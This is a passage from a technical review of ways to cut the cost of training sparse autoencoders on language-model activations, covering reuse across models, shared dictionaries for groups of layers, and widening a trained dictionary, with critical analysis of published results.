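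The first failure took little training to repair. The researchers fine-tuned the Mistral base SAE on 5 million tokens of chat-model activations, compared with 800 million for the chat SAE trained from scratch. With the long activations included, the fine-tuned SAE had similar reconstruction error to the chat SAE and a lower L0. Fine-tuning used 160 times fewer tokens but only about ten times fewer training steps, because its batches were smaller. The researchers did not try this on Gemma, check whether the repaired SAE's latents were as interpretable, or train a randomly initialized SAE on the same 5 million tokens. That last comparison matters because Ghosh and colleagues got only modestly worse reconstruction from 5 million tokens than from 500 million on Gemma 2 2B.

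Later work gives some detail on where reuse fails. *DLM-Scope* (2026) covers Dream-7B, a language model that generates text by diffusion instead of one token at a time. SAEs trained on the base model worked well on the instruction-tuned version at five of the six layers tested, but at the deepest layer they affected the model's loss differently from SAEs trained on that version. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports tests of existing SAEs on models with some weights set to zero. In Gemma 3 1B, removing half the weights by a method that accounts for activations raised the FVU from 0.011 to 0.024. Removing the smallest weights instead raised it to 0.077 and lowered L0 from 11.4 to 4.5.

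Two models trained separately don't share coordinates in this way, even if they have the same architecture and data. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) applied an SAE from one Pythia-70M training run to other runs with different random initial weights. At most layers, its reconstructions were worse than guessing the average activation. First applying a rotation fitted on one batch of activations raised explained variance to between 0.85 and 0.99.

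The latents matched less well than the reconstructions suggest. After the rotation, the average correlation between a latent's activity in two runs was only 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer. In a smaller model, McCann's SAEs also explained 94% to 98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. The score after fitting a map can therefore be good because the map has aligned the main directions of variation, even if individual latents don't match their features.

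### One set of latents for several models

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) reuse the meanings of latents instead of their weights. They trained one set of 32,768 latents on four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder, decoder and biases, so the shared "dictionary" is a common numbering of latents rather than a set of directions, as the term has meant so far. For example, latent 8,319 responds to the word "free" in all four models.

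About half the time during training, the SAE selects the 128 latents for a piece of text using all the models together. The other half of the time, it selects them using one model picked at random, so that it also works when only one model is running. Either way, the SAE reconstructs each model's activation from the selected latents. Each model's latents must also help reconstruct the other models' activations.

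To add a fifth model, Ognev and colleagues freeze everything belonging to the first four and train a new encoder, decoder and biases. Half the time, the old models' votes determine which latents the new model must use, and the rest of the time the selection comes from the new model alone. Any descriptions already written for the latents can then apply to the new model.

On the original four models, the shared SAE explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs. It therefore explained 96.6% as much variance and left about 17% more unexplained. When Ognev and colleagues left out one of the four models and added it later, the shared SAE explained 97% to 98% as much of that model's variance as a separate SAE trained for the same eight passes over the data, and about 94% to 96% as much as separate SAEs trained until they stopped improving. On the instruction-tuned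 version of Llama, whose base model was already in the set, the shared SAE matched a separate one.

Freezing the latents reduces the work of describing them, but not the work of training SAEs. Each new model needs as many weights as a separate SAE of the same width, and most SAEs with frozen latents did slightly worse than separate ones after equal training. The evidence that descriptions can be reused covers only part of the dictionary. In a sample of 100 latents, only about 11% of the shared descriptions passed the clarity test on a given model, although the rate for separate SAEs was no better.

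Ognev and colleagues also tried attaching a new model to the Qwen model's existing encoder and decoder using only fitted linear maps. For Gemma 3 1B, this reached 69% of a separate SAE's explained variance, compared with 98% when they trained a new encoder and decoder. Gemma's activations have fewer dimensions than Qwen's, so a lack of dimensions can't explain the gap.

### What this means for layers of one model

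Neighbouring layers should be an easier case than different models. They have the same width, so the maps need not discard any dimensions, and the residual stream carries much of its content forward in the same coordinates. A small model's SAE gave a useful head start on Pythia-160M, so a neighbouring layer's SAE should give one too, although nobody has shown that the head start is as large.

A fitted map could correct differences in scale, average activation and shared rotation before training begins, but it could not add new features. The two maps would add little overhead, because they have $2n^2$ weights and the SAE has about $2mn$. At an expansion factor ($m/n$) of 32, the maps have about 3% as many weights as the SAE.

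The Greek example suggests that a map fitted mainly to common features could distort the direction of a rare feature that the residual stream carries forward unchanged. Plain copying would keep that direction exactly. Penalising the map for departing from the identity map, which changes nothing, would reduce the risk of distortion.

No one appears to have published a test that fits a map between two layers, folds it into an SAE and then continues training. Ghilardi and colleagues copied the weights unchanged. The closest experiment is the tuned-lens test by Lawson and colleagues, but it trained a single SAE for all layers from random weights. Converting the activations with the lens lowered the FVU from 0.097 to 0.030 on Pythia-70M, from 0.106 to 0.088 on Pythia-160M and from 0.081 to 0.073 on Pythia-410M. These figures somewhat overstate the maps' benefit, because Lawson and colleagues measured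 the error on the converted activations. The increase in the language model's loss from using the SAE's reconstructions disappeared on Pythia-160M but doubled on Pythia-410M, from 0.41 to 0.83.

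## Training one dictionary for a group of similar layers

A warm start shortens training but still produces one SAE per layer, so there are just as many latents to describe. Sharing an SAE between neighbouring layers reduces both the training and the number of latents. Ghilardi, Belotti and Molinari (2024) introduced this method on Pythia-160M in *Efficient Training of Sparse Autoencoders for Large Language Models via Layer Groups*. The revised version, *Group-SAE* (Ghilardi et al., EMNLP 2025), added a rule for choosing how many groups to divide the layers into and covered three Pythia models with up to about a billion parameters.

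A group SAE uses the same equations as an ordinary SAE. It takes one activation at a time, from any layer in its group, and receives no other information about which layer the activation came from.

### How the groups are formed

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the language model over 10 million tokens and average the angular distance (the angle between two activations, divided by pi) for every pair of layers. Leave out the last layer, which is far from all the others.
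2. Put each remaining layer in its own group, then repeatedly merge the two closest groups. The distance between two groups is the largest distance between any layer in one and any layer in the other.
3. Choose the smallest number of groups whose *average maximum angular distance* (AMAD) is below 0.2.
4. Train one SAE per group, drawing each activation from a randomly chosen layer in the group.

The merging rule in step 2 is complete-linkage clustering. It keeps groups from growing into long chains whose two ends have little in common, which could happen if groups merged whenever their nearest layers were close. Clustering also avoids a large search, since there are 319,770 ways to cut 23 layers into nine runs of consecutive layers. The rule doesn't require a group's layers to be consecutive, but in all three models they were.

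AMAD takes the largest distance inside each group and averages it over the $G$ groups:

$$\text{AMAD}(G) = \frac{1}{G} \sum_{g=1}^{G} \max_{i,j \in g} d_{ij}.$$

A group with only one layer contributes zero. For Pythia-160M the rule gives six groups. We can recover their largest distances from the AMAD values that Ghilardi and colleagues list for each number of groups:

| Layers in the group | Largest distance |
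|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 3, 4 | 0.21 |
| 5, 6 | 0.20 |
| 7, 8 | 0.25 |
| 9, 10 | 0.23 |

Before rounding, the average is 0.179. With five groups, layer 2 would join layers 0 and 1, and the AMAD would rise to 0.231, so six is the smallest number of groups that passes.

A partition can have an AMAD below 0.2 even if some of its groups exceed that distance. Layers 7 and 8 are 0.25 apart, and the five pairs average about 0.215. The AMAD falls below 0.2 only because layer 2, which is in a group by itself, counts as zero. Someone who needs a dictionary that works well for every layer could limit the largest distance in any group instead of the average.

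The same rule gives Pythia-410M nine groups, with an AMAD of 0.187, and Pythia-1B six groups, with an AMAD of 0.191. Each group contains two to four layers. Eight groups for Pythia-410M narrowly failed the rule, with an AMAD of 0.202.

To find the threshold, Ghilardi and colleagues trained group SAEs for every possible number of groups and plotted their quality against AMAD. Reconstruction worsened faster once AMAD exceeded about 0.2. They chose the threshold using the same three models they reported results on, so it still needs to be tested on other models.

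There may also be no natural cut-off. The 2024 version of the paper tried one to five groups on Pythia-160M and found no clear point to stop merging. Crosscoders are a different design, with separate weights for each layer. When Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) varied how many layers each crosscoder latent covered, in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, the loss changed almost linearly. The value of 0.2 is probably best treated as a reasonable default.

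The groups look more stable than the threshold. The 2024 version measured distances on 5 million tokens instead of 10 million and found the same groupings of Pythia-160M's layers for every number of groups from one to five.

### What grouping saves

Collecting activations costs $A$ and training one SAE costs $T$, so SAEs for $L$ layers cost $A + LT$. A group SAE has the same width as a per-layer SAE and trains on the same number of activations, so $G$ of them cost $A + GT$. The fraction saved is

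$$1 - \frac{A + GT}{A + LT} = \frac{(L-G)\,T}{A + LT} = \left(1 - \frac{G}{L}\right) \frac{LT}{A + LT}.$$

The first factor on the right is the share of SAEs that grouping removes. The second is the share of total compute that goes into training SAEs, which is always below 1. The saving therefore can't exceed $1 - G/L$, however wide the SAEs are.

Ghilardi and colleagues calculated the totals for a billion tokens and an expansion factor of 16. They are in units of $10^{18}$ operations:

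| Model | Groups | Per-layer total | Grouped total | Published saving | Ceiling with the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 6 | 1.34 | 0.77 | 42.5% | 42% |
| Pythia-410M | 9 | 4.73 | 2.21 | 53.3% | 58% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 | 12.48 | 5.77 | 53.7% | 56% |

The final column adds the SAE that the last layer needs. With it, Pythia-160M has seven SAEs for 12 layers, so the ceiling is $1 - 7/12$, or 41.7%. Pythia-410M has ten for 24 layers, and Pythia-1B has seven for 16.

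The published saving for Pythia-160M is slightly above this ceiling, so it can't include an SAE for the last layer. Solving the published totals for $A$ and $T$ shows that the estimated saving for the complete set falls to 35–39% for Pythia-160M, about 50% for Pythia-410M, and 48–51% for Pythia-1B. The ranges reflect uncertainty about whether the published per-layer totals already cover the last layer.

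These savings are calculated from operation counts, not from measured training times. They should get closer to the ceiling as SAEs get wider. For Llama-3.1 8B at an expansion factor of 32, training a full set of SAEs takes about thirteen times as much compute as running the model, so halving the number of SAEs would save about 46%. But the largest model in the published tests has about a billion parameters, and nobody seems to have reported how many groups an 8-billion-parameter model would need.

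Grouping also has two benefits that the formula doesn't include. It saves disk space, because each token needs only one stored activation per group, and it leaves fewer latents to describe. With the last layer included, Pythia-160M needs about 86,000 latents instead of 147,000.

### How much reconstruction suffers

The 2025 tests used only TopK SAEs with 128 active latents, so L0 was the same throughout. The tests measured FVU and the percentage increase in the language model's loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation. Grouping raised FVU by about 0.015 and the loss increase by about 0.62 percentage points compared with full-size per-layer SAEs.

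Grouping increased FVU by 0.015, from a small baseline. The group SAEs had an average FVU of 0.143 over the three models. If the increase is also an average over the models, the per-layer SAEs had an FVU of about 0.128, and grouping left about 12% more variance unexplained. The language model's loss rose by about 6.1% with the group SAEs and about 5.5% with the per-layer SAEs, so the rise was about 11% larger with grouping.

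The relative increase could be larger, about 25% in squared error, if the published FVU values were calculated without the squares, as in the paper's printed training loss.

To test whether grouping layers is a good use of compute, the paper compares its group SAEs with two alternatives that use the same amount. One forms the same number of groups but spaces them evenly through the model. The other trains a narrower SAE for every layer.

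| Method | Pythia-160M FVU | Pythia-410M FVU | Pythia-1B FVU | Pythia-160M loss increase | Pythia-410M loss increase | Pythia-1B loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups by angular distance | 0.108 | 0.138 | 0.182 | 6.01% | 5.94% | 6.43% |
| Evenly spaced groups | 0.114 | 0.145 | 0.189 | 5.40% | 6.01% | 6.63% |
| Narrower per-layer SAEs | 0.115 | 0.146 | 0.188 | 7.37% | 7.10% | 8.10% |

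The best evidence for grouping is that the group SAEs beat the narrower SAEs on both measures in every model. Their FVU was 3% to 6% lower, and they did 16% to 21% less damage to the language model. Because training compute is proportional to width, matching compute also gives the two methods about the same total number of latents. For Pythia-160M, six group SAEs have 73,728 latents in total, and eleven narrower SAEs would have about 6,700 each. A group SAE gives each layer 12,288 latents, which helped even though other layers use them too.

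The case for measuring angular distance is weaker. Even spacing had a slightly higher FVU in all three models, and in Pythia-1B it was no better than the narrower SAEs. But in Pythia-160M it did clearly less damage to the language model, 5.40% against 6.01%. An even split of 11 layers into six groups must also have five pairs and one single layer, so the two partitions differ only in which layer is left unpaired. The table has no margins of error, and repeating the runs with different seeds would show whether such a small change in grouping matters.

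The 2024 version also tested group SAEs on the three circuit tasks from the layer-transfer experiments, using JumpReLU SAEs with an expansion factor of 8. The group SAEs did about as well as per-layer SAEs or slightly better. With the most important 5% of active latents, they recovered 75% of baseline performance on average. Even one SAE shared by all 11 layers stayed close to the baseline. As in the transfer experiments, these tasks provide little evidence about whether the group SAEs kept rarer features.

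### What happens to the latents

A shared SAE must fit the features of several layers into one dictionary. Suppose two layers each need $m$ latents, and 80% of each layer's latents could serve both. Together the layers need $1.2m$ latents, but the group SAE has only $m$, so it lacks room for a sixth of them. It must drop the features those latents would represent or combine them with others, and the loss favours keeping the features that reduce the average error most. Kaneko and colleagues similarly object that one SAE for several layers may miss abstractions specific to each.

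Ghilardi and colleagues ran the group SAEs on a million tokens and recorded how often each shared latent was active at each layer. Most latents peaked at one layer and were active less often at its neighbours. The spread was wider in larger models and in early layers.

Latents that peaked at the first or last layer of a group were more specific to that layer, perhaps partly because of where the groups end. A feature centred on a middle layer can also appear in the layers on both sides of it, but an edge layer has only one neighbour in its group. Grouping removes duplicate latents only within a group. In Pythia-160M, layers 4 and 5 are in different groups, so a feature present at both may need a latent in each SAE.

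This pattern must come from coarser partitions or the larger models. The six groups chosen for Pythia-160M can't have produced it, because they are pairs of layers and a pair has no middle layer. The pattern is therefore weak evidence about what happens inside a pair.

The paper also uses MMCS to compare dictionaries. The 2025 version measures it from the per-layer SAE to the group SAE, which is the useful direction for detecting lost features. The 2024 version defined it in the opposite direction, so a latent used only for layer 8 would lower the group's score against layer 7 even if the group SAE had lost nothing from layer 7.

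Ghilardi and colleagues plot the MMCS results by layer and number of groups without listing the values. In the 2024 version, they interpret the results as further evidence that adjacent layers share features. But neither version includes a baseline from different seeds, so we can't tell how much of any mismatch comes from sharing a dictionary.

To measure interpretability, the 2025 version had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, describe 64 randomly chosen latents per SAE. It wrote each description from ten passages that activated the latent and ten random passages. It then used the description to pick out passages that activate the latent (*detection*) and to judge whether highlighted words were the ones that activate it (*fuzzing*). Group SAEs scored about as well as per-layer SAEs.

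A sample of 64 is about 0.5% of a Pythia-160M dictionary and 0.2% of a Pythia-1B one. If sharing had ruined a fraction $p$ of the latents, the chance of drawing none of them would be

$$(1 - p)^{64}.$$

This is 53% for $p = 1\%$ (about 120 latents in Pythia-160M) and still 5% for $p = 4.5\%$ (about 550 latents). Finding one or two bad latents would also prove little, because ordinary SAEs have some too.

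Small differences in the average would also be hard to detect, as with the human ratings of transferred SAEs. By the same estimate, a comparison of two SAEs could miss a gap of up to about 14 percentage points. Comparing the pooled results of six group SAEs with those of 11 per-layer SAEs could still miss a gap of up to about 5 points.

A larger sample would still miss any feature that the group SAE has dropped, because the test only covers latents that exist. It could also miss a latent that means one thing at layer 7 and something else at layer 8, since a description based mostly on layer 7 could still score fairly well on mixed examples. Scoring each latent separately at each layer would reveal the difference.

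In the 2024 version of the paper, human annotators judged 96 latents and found group SAEs about as interpretable as per-layer ones. But when one SAE served all 11 layers, they found its latents more polysemantic overall, which the paper attributes to increased interference. Some latents were still clearly interpretable at every layer.

### One dictionary for every layer

Lawson and colleagues trained a *multi-layer SAE*, a single dictionary shared by every layer of the residual stream. They wanted to follow latents from layer to layer, not to save compute. Each multi-layer SAE trained on every layer's activation for each of one billion tokens, so for Pythia-160M it processed 12 billion activations. This takes about as much compute as training 12 ordinary SAEs.

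A multi-layer SAE therefore saves latents but no training compute. It is still a useful comparison for group SAEs because each layer contributes as much data as it would to an SAE of its own. The results for Pythia-70M, with 32,768 latents and 32 active at a time, show what sharing alone costs:

| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FVU, separate SAEs | 0.067 | 0.101 | 0.102 | 0.091 | 0.136 |
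| FVU, multi-layer SAE | 0.069 | 0.112 | 0.121 | 0.104 | 0.137 |
| Loss increase, separate SAEs | 0.182 | 0.254 | 0.542 | 0.499 | 0.369 |
| Loss increase, multi-layer SAE | 0.161 | 0.230 | 0.644 | 0.502 | 0.432 |

On average, sharing raised FVU by 9% and the damage to the language model by 7%, though the damage was lower at the first two layers. These increases are small given that one dictionary replaced five, but the dictionaries were wide for such a small model, with an expansion factor of 64. A narrower shared dictionary would have less room for each layer's own features.

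When Lawson and colleagues ran each single-layer SAE on a neighbouring layer, it left between 30% and 47% of the variance unexplained, so the layers are not interchangeable. The multi-layer SAE must therefore have learned directions that work at several layers, or different latents for different layers.

To find out which, they looked at how each latent's activity was distributed over layers. Suppose that three quarters of a latent's total activation occurs at layer 2 and one quarter at layer 4. Its average layer is 2.5, and the variance around that average is

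$$0.75 \times 0.5^2 + 0.25 \times 1.5^2 = 0.75.$$

A latent that is active at only one layer has a variance of zero. Over 10 million tokens and eight language models, the average variance of a single latent was 54% to 88% of the variance for all latents combined, so most latents were active at several layers. This share generally rose with model size, consistent with the wider spread that Ghilardi and colleagues found in larger models.

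On a single token, however, a latent's variance was only about 1% to 10% of its variance over all tokens. So a latent that is active at layers 2 and 4 overall may be active at layer 2 on one token and at layer 4 on another, but seldom at both on the same token.

The results for group SAEs also combine many tokens, so a latent that appears at layers 7 and 8 may not be tracking a feature that the model carries from one layer to the next. The model may compute the same feature at different depths for different tokens, or the SAE may be using one latent for two purposes.

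The limit on active latents could also produce this pattern. A feature may remain in the residual stream while newer, stronger features push its latent out of the top 32. In line with this, Lawson and colleagues found that allowing more active latents per token made latents active at more layers, up to a point. The group SAEs allowed 128, so their latents may stay active across more layers for a single token, but Ghilardi and colleagues didn't measure this.

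How much latents appear to be shared between layers also depends on the measure. A latent active equally at layers 0 and 5 has a variance of 6.25, while one active equally at layers 2, 3 and 4 has a variance of only 0.67, although it covers more layers. As dictionaries got wider, sharing appeared to increase when measured by variance, but the number of layers at which a latent was regularly active fell. A claim that latents are "more shared" in one SAE than in another is therefore ambiguous unless the measure is specified.

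### Features that rotate with depth

Each latent in a group SAE has one decoder direction for all the layers in its group. Lindsey and colleagues found that a single direction is often a poor fit. In an 18-layer model, most features' directions drifted substantially across layers, even between layers where the feature remained strong, although they were much more stable than chance would predict.

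When a feature rotates by 30 degrees between two layers, an unchanged copy of the first layer's latent recovers only 75% of the feature's squared length at the second. A shared latent can point halfway between the two directions, 15 degrees from each, and recover $\cos^2 15° \approx 93\%$ at both layers. If the rotation is 60 degrees, the shared latent recovers 75% at both. The SAE could instead use a separate latent for each layer and recover the full squared length at both, but it would then have one fewer latent for other features.

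Which option gives the lower loss depends on how common the feature is. Take a feature that occurs on 1% of tokens with a strength of 10. With a 30-degree rotation, the halfway direction leaves an average squared error of

$$0.01 \times 10^2 \times \sin^2 15° \approx 0.07.$$

A second latent for this feature would remove that error. If the latent instead represented a missing feature of the same strength that occurs on 0.1% of tokens, it would remove an error of $0.001 \times 10^2 = 0.1$. It is therefore better to keep the compromise and use the latent for the rare feature. With a 60-degree rotation, the compromise leaves an error of 0.25, so it is better to give the common feature two latents and leave the rare one out. This calculation assumes that no other latents make up for the error, but it shows how rotation can push rare features out of a shared dictionary.

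In larger groups, a single shared direction fits the first and last layers worst. If a feature rotates steadily by 15 degrees per layer over four layers, the best single direction is 22.5 degrees from the feature in the first and last layers and 7.5 degrees from it in the middle two. It loses about 15% of the feature's squared length in the outer layers and 2% in the middle ones. Separate latents would therefore reduce reconstruction error more in the outer layers, which could be another reason latents there are more layer-specific.

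Lawson and colleagues checked whether their multi-layer SAEs contained rotated copies of the same latent. They compared the cosines between decoder directions with those in an artificial dictionary of noisy copies, where copies of the same direction had a cosine of about 0.5. The trained dictionaries had few such pairs, and in the Pythia models the average cosine between a latent and its nearest neighbour was only 0.18 to 0.28. So these SAEs did not contain many slightly rotated copies. They could have learned compromise directions, left features out, or contained copies rotated too far for this test to detect.

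### Fewer examples from each layer

A group SAE trains on a billion activations in total, however many layers it covers. Each layer in a pair therefore supplies about 500 million, and each layer in a group of four supplies 250 million. In Pythia-160M's one-layer group, that layer supplies all one billion.

This makes little difference for a feature that keeps the same direction throughout the group, because examples from every layer train the same latent. The shortage affects features found at only one layer. If such a feature occurs once in every million tokens, it appears about 1,000 times in the training data of a per-layer SAE, but only about 250 times in that of an SAE for four layers. A shared dictionary also has the least room for these layer-specific features.

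Training each group SAE on a billion tokens per layer would separate the effect of sharing from the effect of having less data, but it would also remove the saving in training compute. The closest existing test is the multi-layer SAE for Pythia-70M, which was trained on full data from every layer. Its FVU was still 9% higher than that of separate SAEs, so having less data is unlikely to explain all of the increase in error from grouping.

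Choosing the layer at random could be wasteful. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, trained a shared SAE together with a small *router*, which adds up a token's activations from several layers and uses the sum to choose one layer. They tested this design, RouteSAE, on the middle half of the layers in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with 100 million tokens. Replacing the chosen activation with its reconstruction changed the language model's output less than it did with random routing or with an ordinary TopK SAE at one fixed layer. Random routing sometimes found a larger number of interpretable latents than RouteSAE, but that number fell faster as L0 rose.

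RouteSAE isn't a direct replacement for a group SAE, though. Its router may pick a layer where a reconstruction error does little harm, while a fixed-layer SAE always reconstructs the same layer. Someone studying layer 7 also needs a good reconstruction of layer 7 on every token, including tokens for which the router would pick another layer.

Keeping one SAE per layer and training each on half as many tokens would also halve the SAE training compute, and it is simpler than grouping layers. The published comparisons for group SAEs don't include this option. In Koriagin and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1 8B, halving the longest run at the same expansion factor of 16 left only about 1% more variance unexplained, compared with about 12% more for grouping in the Pythia models. The models and sparsity levels differ, so these figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that shorter runs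 could save as much compute with less damage to reconstruction. Having fewer latents to describe may be a stronger reason to group layers than saving compute.

Grouping could also be the first stage of a warm start. A researcher could train the six group SAEs for Pythia-160M, copy each shared one to its two layers, and fine-tune the ten copies on a tenth of the usual tokens. That would take as much SAE training as seven full runs instead of 11, or 36% less. Each layer would get its own decoder directions, which could correct the compromises caused by rotation. Because each latent would have the same index in both copies, it would be easy to see which latents had moved. No one appears to have published a test of this.

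## Growing a wide dictionary from a narrow one

Grouping layers reduces the number of dictionaries but not the compute needed to train each one. That compute rises steeply with width, so researchers can also reduce it by training a narrow SAE first, then adding latents and continuing at the larger width. Someone who already has a narrow SAE could extend it the same way instead of starting again.

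### Adding latents

Growing an SAE from $m$ latents to $m + N$ takes four steps:

1. Train an SAE with $m$ latents.
2. Copy its encoder weights, biases and decoder directions into the first $m$ places of a larger SAE, along with the offset $\mathbf{c}$ and any thresholds.
3. Choose starting weights for the $N$ new latents.
4. Resume training on the same layer, updating either every latent or only the new ones.

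In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) widen a trained SAE by adding new latents. Each new latent starts as a random vector of length 0.1, used for both its encoder weights and its decoder direction. In their main experiments on Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2 1B, they trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents and trained it on another 250 million. As a control, they trained a copy without the new latents on the same extra tokens.

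They wanted to see how new latents change the old ones, so they did not measure compute savings. Most of their SAEs also grew very little. Adding 64 latents to a dictionary of 8,192 increases its width by less than 1%, a much smaller change than doubling it.

Chanin and colleagues found that most new latents died almost immediately in SAEs with a strong L1 penalty. To prevent this, they lowered the penalty when they added the latents and then gradually raised it again. They kept it at or above a fixed minimum so that the old latents would not change much in the meantime.

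### Keeping the output unchanged

When researchers widen other kinds of network, they often choose starting weights that make the larger network compute exactly what the smaller one did. In an SAE, this would require the new latents to add nothing to the reconstruction at first, but a latent that adds nothing may be unable to learn.

Let $\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$ be the reconstruction error. For an active latent in a ReLU or TopK SAE, the gradients of the squared error are

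$$\frac{\partial \|\mathbf{r}\|^2}{\partial \mathbf{d}_i} = -2 f_i\, \mathbf{r}, \qquad \frac{\partial \|\mathbf{r}\|^2}{\partial \mathbf{e}_i} = -2(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{r})\, \mathbf{x}.$$

For an inactive latent, both are zero.

One option is to set the new decoder directions to zero. An active latent would then add nothing to the reconstruction but could still learn, because the first gradient of its decoder direction depends on $f_i$ and the error. However, many training programs rescale every decoder direction to length 1 after each step, which is impossible for a zero vector. SAEs with an L1 penalty need this rule or a substitute for it. Otherwise they could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving a latent's values and doubling its decoder direction. The rule is optional for TopK SAEs, although Gao and colleagues found that it slightly improved reconstruction.

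Another option is to give the new latents strongly negative biases, so they never activate. The output stays the same, but both gradients are zero, so the latents remain dead.

TopK adds another difficulty because it fixes the number of active latents. Suppose $K = 2$ and the two highest scores on a token are 5 and 3. If a new latent scores 4, it replaces the latent that scored 3, and the reconstruction changes even if the new latent's decoder direction is zero. If the new latent scores 2, the reconstruction stays the same, but the new latent learns nothing from that token. Raising $K$ would make room for new latents, but it would also raise L0 and make the wider SAE hard to compare with the narrow one.

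A latent can also be split in two. Each copy gets half the original encoder weights and bias and the full decoder direction, so the copies' contributions add up to the original's. In a ReLU SAE, this changes neither the output nor the L1 penalty, but two latents are active whenever the original would have been. In a TopK SAE, the halved scores may no longer be among the $K$ largest.

Two exact copies also receive the same gradients and never diverge. We could separate them by adding a small vector to one decoder direction and subtracting it from the other. The sum of the two directions stays the same, apart from a slight change if the program rescales both to length 1.

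### The auxiliary loss for dead latents

TopK and BatchTopK SAEs usually train with an extra loss term that can rescue latents which never activate. Chanin and colleagues relied on it to keep new latents alive in their BatchTopK SAEs. In the version by Gao and colleagues, the training program takes the dead latents with the highest scores on each token, typically 512 of them, and uses their values and decoder directions to predict the error that the main reconstruction left. If $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is that prediction, the full loss is

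$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \alpha\, \|\mathbf{r} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\|_2^2,$$

with $\alpha$ typically 1/32. The dead latents receive gradients even though they are not among the top $K$, and they move towards whatever the live latents fail to reconstruct. This adds only about 10% to the compute, because the SAE has already calculated every latent's score.

Waiting 10 million tokens before counting a latent as dead is a drawback when growing a dictionary. With batches of 4,096 tokens, a new latent that never reaches the top $K$ would go about 2,400 steps without learning. Marking all new latents as dead from the start would avoid this delay.

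### Where new latents should start

Random directions are the simplest choice for the new latents, but in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given feature. Perturbed copies of old latents start in directions the model uses. This should help if the wider SAE needs finer versions of what it already has, but the copies are a poor start for features the narrow SAE missed.

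Reconstruction errors show more directly which features are missing. If the narrow SAE reconstructs $(2, 0.65)$ as $(2, 0)$, the error is $(0, 0.65)$, and a new latent along $(0, 1)$ can remove it. In real data, though, one token may contain several missing features, and its error mixes them. A random sample of errors would also contain few examples of rare features, the weakness Peigné suspected in dictionaries initialised from data samples.

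The most useful comparison comes from *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (Koriagin, Aksenov et al., 2025), which adapts SAEs to specialised text. The researchers trained a BatchTopK SAE on layer 24 of Qwen 2.5 7B using general educational web pages, then added 1,024 latents for each of three domains: UN debates, chemistry and Russian text. Their method, SAE Boost, freezes the original SAE, trains a small second SAE to predict its errors, and adds the two outputs.

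They compared SAE Boost with adding 1,024 latents directly to the frozen SAE, starting either from random directions or from the latents most active on the new domain. They also tried fine-tuning the whole SAE. Finally, they took the 1,024 latents that fine-tuning had changed most and added those to the original. Every method trained on a billion tokens per domain. These are the results for UN debates:

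| Method | Explained variance, UN debates | L0, UN debates | Explained variance, general text | L0, general text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.695 | 56 | 0.719 | 50 |
| SAE Boost | 0.774 | 61 | 0.719 | 50 |
| New latents, random start | 0.774 | 64 | 0.716 | 52 |
| New latents, most-active start | 0.770 | 64 | 0.714 | 52 |
| Most-changed latents added | 0.703 | 57 | 0.719 | 50 |
| Whole SAE fine-tuned | 0.850 | 50 | 0.515 | 81 |

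Starting from the most active latents was no better than starting from random directions, and perhaps slightly worse. Adding the most-changed latents hardly improved on the original SAE. Koriagin and colleagues suspect that these latents still mostly described the general-text features they started from. Both results count against copying old latents, but the domains contain much that the original SAE had rarely seen. If the text stayed the same, more of the new latents might be refinements of old ones.

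SAE Boost's advantage over a random start is less clear. When the old latents are frozen, training new ones on the original activation is the same as training them on the error:

$$\|\mathbf{x} - (\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{old}} + \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{new}})\|^2 = \|(\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{old}}) - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{new}}\|^2.$$

The remaining difference is probably in the sparsity rule. SAE Boost reserves an average of five places per token for new latents during training, so the new latents do not displace old ones. With ten reserved places, it explained 78.1% of the variance on UN debates at an L0 of 66, slightly more than the random start's 77.4% at an L0 of 64.

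On chemistry and Russian, adding latents directly explained one to two percentage points more variance than SAE Boost but used more latents per token. Because the two methods had different L0s, we can't say which was better on these two domains.

### Freezing or retraining the old latents

Fine-tuning the whole SAE gave by far the best reconstruction of UN debates but badly damaged reconstruction of general text, because the fine-tuning text contained only UN debates. There is little reason to expect such forgetting when an SAE is widened using the same mixture of text it was originally trained on.

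Freezing still has advantages in that case. Descriptions of the old latents remain valid, and training takes less compute because the frozen latents need no updates. But freezing also preserves the narrow SAE's mistakes, including any features it mixed into other latents for lack of room, whereas retraining allows the old latents to change.

New latents can worsen reconstruction if training stops too soon, even when the old ones are frozen. Training SAE Boost on fewer than 100 million tokens lowered explained variance on general text by up to 31%, but after 200 million tokens the change was under 1%. Koriagin and colleagues therefore recommend checking general text as well as the new domain before stopping. Those runs added only 1,024 latents, and doubling a large dictionary might require longer training.

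### How much compute growth could save

Suppose the SAE trains at a fraction $g$ of its final width for a fraction $p$ of its tokens, and then at full width for the rest. If the cost per token is proportional to width, the total cost relative to full-width training is

$$pg + (1 - p) = 1 - p(1 - g).$$

Training on half the tokens at half width and the rest at full width takes 75% of the compute of a full-width run. Using a quarter of the tokens at quarter width, a quarter at half width and the rest at full width would lower this to 69%. Freezing the old latents after the doubling in the first schedule would lower it to about 58%, by the rule of thumb that running a network takes a third as much compute as training it.

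The 25% saving assumes that the widened SAE needs no extra tokens. If the new latents need additional full-width training equal to a quarter of the original budget, the saving disappears. The calculation also leaves out the compute used to produce activations. For a full set of SAEs on Llama-3.1 8B, including it would reduce the saving to about 23% at an expansion factor of 32 and about 19% at a factor of 8.

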